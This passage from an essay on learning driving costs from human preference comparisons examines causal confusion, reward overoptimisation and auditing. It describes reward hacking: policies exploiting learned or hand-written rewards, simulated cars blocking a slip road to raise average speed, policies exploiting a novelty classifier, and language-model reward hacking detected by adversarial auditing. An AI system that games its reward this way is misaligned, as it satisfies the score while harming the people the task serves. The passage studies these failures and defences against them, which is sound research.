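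Newer methods have not removed the problem. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, taught a reward model that a robot should handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube always had the same colour in training. In one image-based task, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicted every held-out preference correctly, but only 5 per cent once the colours were swapped. Training it on four tasks together, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one, raised its accuracy on the swapped colours to 59 per cent.

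Adding a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger", raised accuracy to 98 per cent. The method turns the reason into a direction in the network's internal representation of trajectories, and trains the network to predict the preference mainly from differences along that direction. In another test, increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 barely helped the models trained without reasons, while the model trained with reasons kept improving. Adding reasons to only a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy on one colour-swapped task from 54 to 78 per cent.

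A program supplied all these reasons, and they were always correct. A viewer who says "it left more room" could resolve the case of the slow cars. But the best argument for comparisons was that people can recognise safe driving without being able to say what they recognise. If that is true of this viewer, the reason she gives may mislead the algorithm.

Other kinds of feedback can be just as ambiguous. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) found that, in a scene with a laptop and a cup, no model trained on corrections to a robot's movement could learn that the laptop itself mattered. The models learned to react to the place where the two objects had started out. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares such errors to one in a video game where the coin was always on the right and the trained player learned to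 run right instead of fetching the coin.

### What a search adds

A planner picks the trajectory with the lowest cost, which may be low because the trajectory is good or because the learned cost is wrong about it. Suppose the cost function is right about 999 candidates in 1,000 and wrongly gives the remaining one the lowest cost of all. A test on random trajectories would show an error rate of 0.1 per cent. But the more candidates the planner considered, the more often it would choose a bad one. It would do so in 6 per cent of scenes with 64 candidates, and in 64 per cent with 1,024, the number DriveDPO draws in training.

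A learned reward may fit the observed comparisons well and still be a poor guide once a policy optimises it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes this as making decisions with a misspecified model. The best-known experiments are on language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower quality as measured by a stronger reward model.

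Something similar happens with Waymo's rater feedback score. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 338 rated sequences for training and another 100 for testing. In one version, the training algorithm compared 16 trajectories that all followed the same predicted manoeuvre, such as a left turn. That version's score on the training sequences rose to 8.16, while its score on the test sequences peaked at 7.86 and then fell.

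They also identified two loopholes in the score. It uses the path's position at only two moments, so the path can drift between them, and a policy can settle on whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest to copy. In training they therefore checked the position every second and blended the ratings. With eight kinds of manoeuvre in each comparison group, this raised the best held-out score from 7.99 to 8.21.

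That gain is less certain than it looks because the researchers chose the best checkpoint from each training run by its score on the same 100 sequences. They also acknowledge that so few rated sequences may not represent rare situations well.

### Fresh comparisons, uncertainty and staying close to people

The most direct remedy is to show people the driving that the planner produces with the learned cost and ask for their preferences again. In the slow-car example, a planner using the speed-based cost would soon produce a slow, close pass, and viewers would reject it.

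In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues added comparisons from the latest policy during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 trajectories from that policy, compared them with one another and with the old ones, and continued training. The learned reward still predicted comparisons well, but the policy still performed poorly.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, had more success by starting from a hand-written reward and using comparisons to learn a correction. In one of their four tasks, a fleet of automated cars earns reward for the average speed on a motorway, and the cars learn to block the slip road so that nobody else can join. In each round, the method compares the current policy with a reference policy, which in this task was trained on a few human driving demonstrations. It then adjusts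 the reward, mostly lowering it for behaviour that scored higher under the hand-written reward but that people rejected.

The repaired rewards produced better driving than the reference policy, and the method matched or beat its rivals in all four tasks. The traffic task gave the weakest evidence because it was the only one in which the method never beat every rival by a statistically significant margin. Training a driving policy on the repaired reward for longer did not make it worse, but in a task about giving insulin to diabetics, longer training eventually made the policy worse again. A program answered all the comparisons using the true reward.

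Uncertainty estimates are meant to show where a learned cost is unreliable. A developer trains several cost functions on the same comparisons and distrusts trajectories to which they assign very different costs. The planner can avoid those trajectories, or people can compare them. But if slow cars always won in the training data, all the cost functions may rate slow driving as safe, and the estimated uncertainty will be low even where it is dangerous. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested two methods that chose questions by uncertainty. After two updates, one did about as well as their own method in the traffic task, but both did clearly worse than it in the other tasks. They did not test using uncertainty to restrict the planner.

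The third remedy is to penalise behaviour that strays from human driving or from the trajectories people compared. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unfamiliar behaviour and penalised it in the reward. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped. The policy apparently learned to exploit the classifier as well, and performed even worse. Lu and colleagues penalised departures from the starting policy in all their versions, but the versions that considered only one manoeuvre at a time still got worse, although the penalty was small.

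Planning paths close to the recorded human path also doesn't guarantee that the car will stay close to it when driving. *When the Score Becomes the Target* tested Qwen-Drive, whose training rewarded staying near the human path, in 288 simulated scenes. With a controller that steered the car towards each planned path, reinforcement learning cut road departures from 66 to 27. When the car instead followed each plan exactly until the next one arrived half a second later, reinforcement learning raised departures from 26 to 111. Most plans predicted slowing down, but each new plan tended to set a higher speed than the last.

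Staying close to human driving is also least useful in emergencies, where it matters most, because recordings contain few examples of people handling them. The case for fresh comparisons is the strongest of the three, provided that they include the plans the planner ranks highest and sensible alternatives.

### The parked car again

Knox and colleagues saw no way to evaluate a learned reward fully without already knowing the true one, and they considered blind trust in it unacceptable for driving. They suggested their own checks as a partial test. The first takes an auditor minutes and checks whether the learned cost ranks crashing halfway through a trip as worse than staying parked.

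A learned cost may be meaningless for a parked car if viewers saw only clips of moving cars. The cost of an hour in a parking space is then an extrapolation, and it can take almost any value because the cost per second includes an arbitrary constant. A developer can fix this by including parked cars and whole trips in the comparisons.

The crash-risk test is harder to fix. Suppose viewers prefer a safe arrival to staying parked 95 per cent of the time, and almost always prefer staying parked to a crash. If a safe arrival has a cost of 0, the Bradley–Terry model gives staying parked a cost of ln 19, or about 2.9. The additional cost it gives a crash depends on how often viewers press the wrong button.

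| Viewers who choose the crash over staying parked | Extra cost of a crash | Total cost of a crash | Crash risk at which driving and parking tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 30% |
| 1 in 1 million | 13.8 | 16.8 | 18% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 20.7 | 23.7 | 12% |

The last column is the cost of staying parked divided by the cost of a crash. Even with one slip in a billion answers, a car minimizing the learned cost would accept a crash on one trip in eight rather than stay parked. For it to accept a crash on only one trip in a million, the crash cost would have to be about 2.9 million, which no feasible number of comparisons could distinguish from 100.

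Comparisons between gambles could supply the missing ratio between the cost of a crash and the cost of staying parked. A viewer would choose between staying parked and taking a trip with a stated chance of a crash, and the chance at which she switches would give the ratio. If her answers were reliable, about five comparisons would be enough to find that chance within a factor of two, anywhere between certainty and one in 100 million.

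But people judge very small probabilities poorly. One in a million and one in 10 million both sound like "almost never", and a viewer who treats them alike leaves the crash cost uncertain by a factor of ten. A preference for certainty, as in Allais's example, could also make the viewer's answer depend on whether the alternative is perfectly safe. Describing the risk as one crash among a million trips in a city might help, but few viewers have ever had to make such a judgement.

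An auditor can instead compare the learned cost with risks that society already accepts or forbids. Knox and colleagues note that American law lets 16- and 17-year-olds drive but bans drunk driving, which gives very rough bounds on the acceptable crash rate. A learned cost that makes a crash on one trip in eight acceptable fails any such standard. The auditor then knows that the crash cost is too low, but has to find the right figure outside the comparisons.

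### What an auditor could establish

An auditor can find faults by changing one thing at a time. To test for the mistake about slow cars, she would keep the car's speed fixed, move its path closer to the cyclist and check that the cost rises. *When the Score Becomes the Target* used this technique on PDMS, shifting trajectories sideways into the oncoming lane without changing their speeds. It kept 42 pairs that were nearly equal in everything the score measures. The shifted cars drove an average of 8.8 m against the traffic, but their average score differed from that of the originals by 0.00002.

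She can also run a strong planner against the learned cost and have people review the lowest-cost trajectories it finds. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) automates a version of this for language models. One model searches for answers the reward model overrates, while another learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal activity and later withholds the reward for suspicious answers. The second model can only learn from the exploits the first one finds.

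An audit that finds no faults proves much less than one that finds a fault. If an auditor checks 3,000 random trajectories and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95 per cent confident that the cost function is wrong about fewer than one in 1,000. As the earlier example shows, an error rate close to that limit could still make a planner with 1,024 candidates choose badly most of the time. If the manufacturer installs a better planner, it will search among different trajectories, so the auditor has to start again.

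The auditor also cannot measure how far the learned cost is from what people want. *DriveReward* reports a gap between its learned scores and the PDMS formula they imitate, but a cost learned from people has no formula to compare it with. Even with a formula, the size of the gap depends on which trajectories the auditor measures it on. Tien and colleagues found that a reward trained on noisy answers was closer to the true reward than one trained on perfect answers when measured on the training trajectories, but further from it on the trajectories that policies produced.

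Defenders of learned costs can reply that hand-written costs have the same problem, and the evidence largely supports them. Reinforcement learning on PDMS raised the smaller ReCogDrive planner's score from 86.3 to 90.5 out of 100, but the planner also drove against traffic more often. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both, so this decline is not inevitable. In one scene, a plan that visibly swung from side to side scored 98, while the human driver scored 88. Nobody could have predicted Qwen-Drive's road departures from reading the formula.

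But some faults are easier to find in a formula than in a neural network. A reader of PDMS can see that it leaves out driving direction, and a reader of the collision-only reward in *DriveMind* (2025) can predict that the car will hardly move. An auditor has to experiment to find out what a neural network does not account for, and she may not think of the right experiment. A hand-written crash penalty also applies on roads that nobody has filmed, though the car must still recognise the crash.

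A fault in a formula is also easier to repair. An engineer who finds that clearance counts for too little can raise its weight and work out which rankings change. With a neural network, she has to add comparisons and retrain it, which may change the scores it gives to trajectories that had nothing to do with clearance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw this effect in competing methods, whose performance sometimes fell as more answers came in, because a small change in the learned reward could produce a very different policy.
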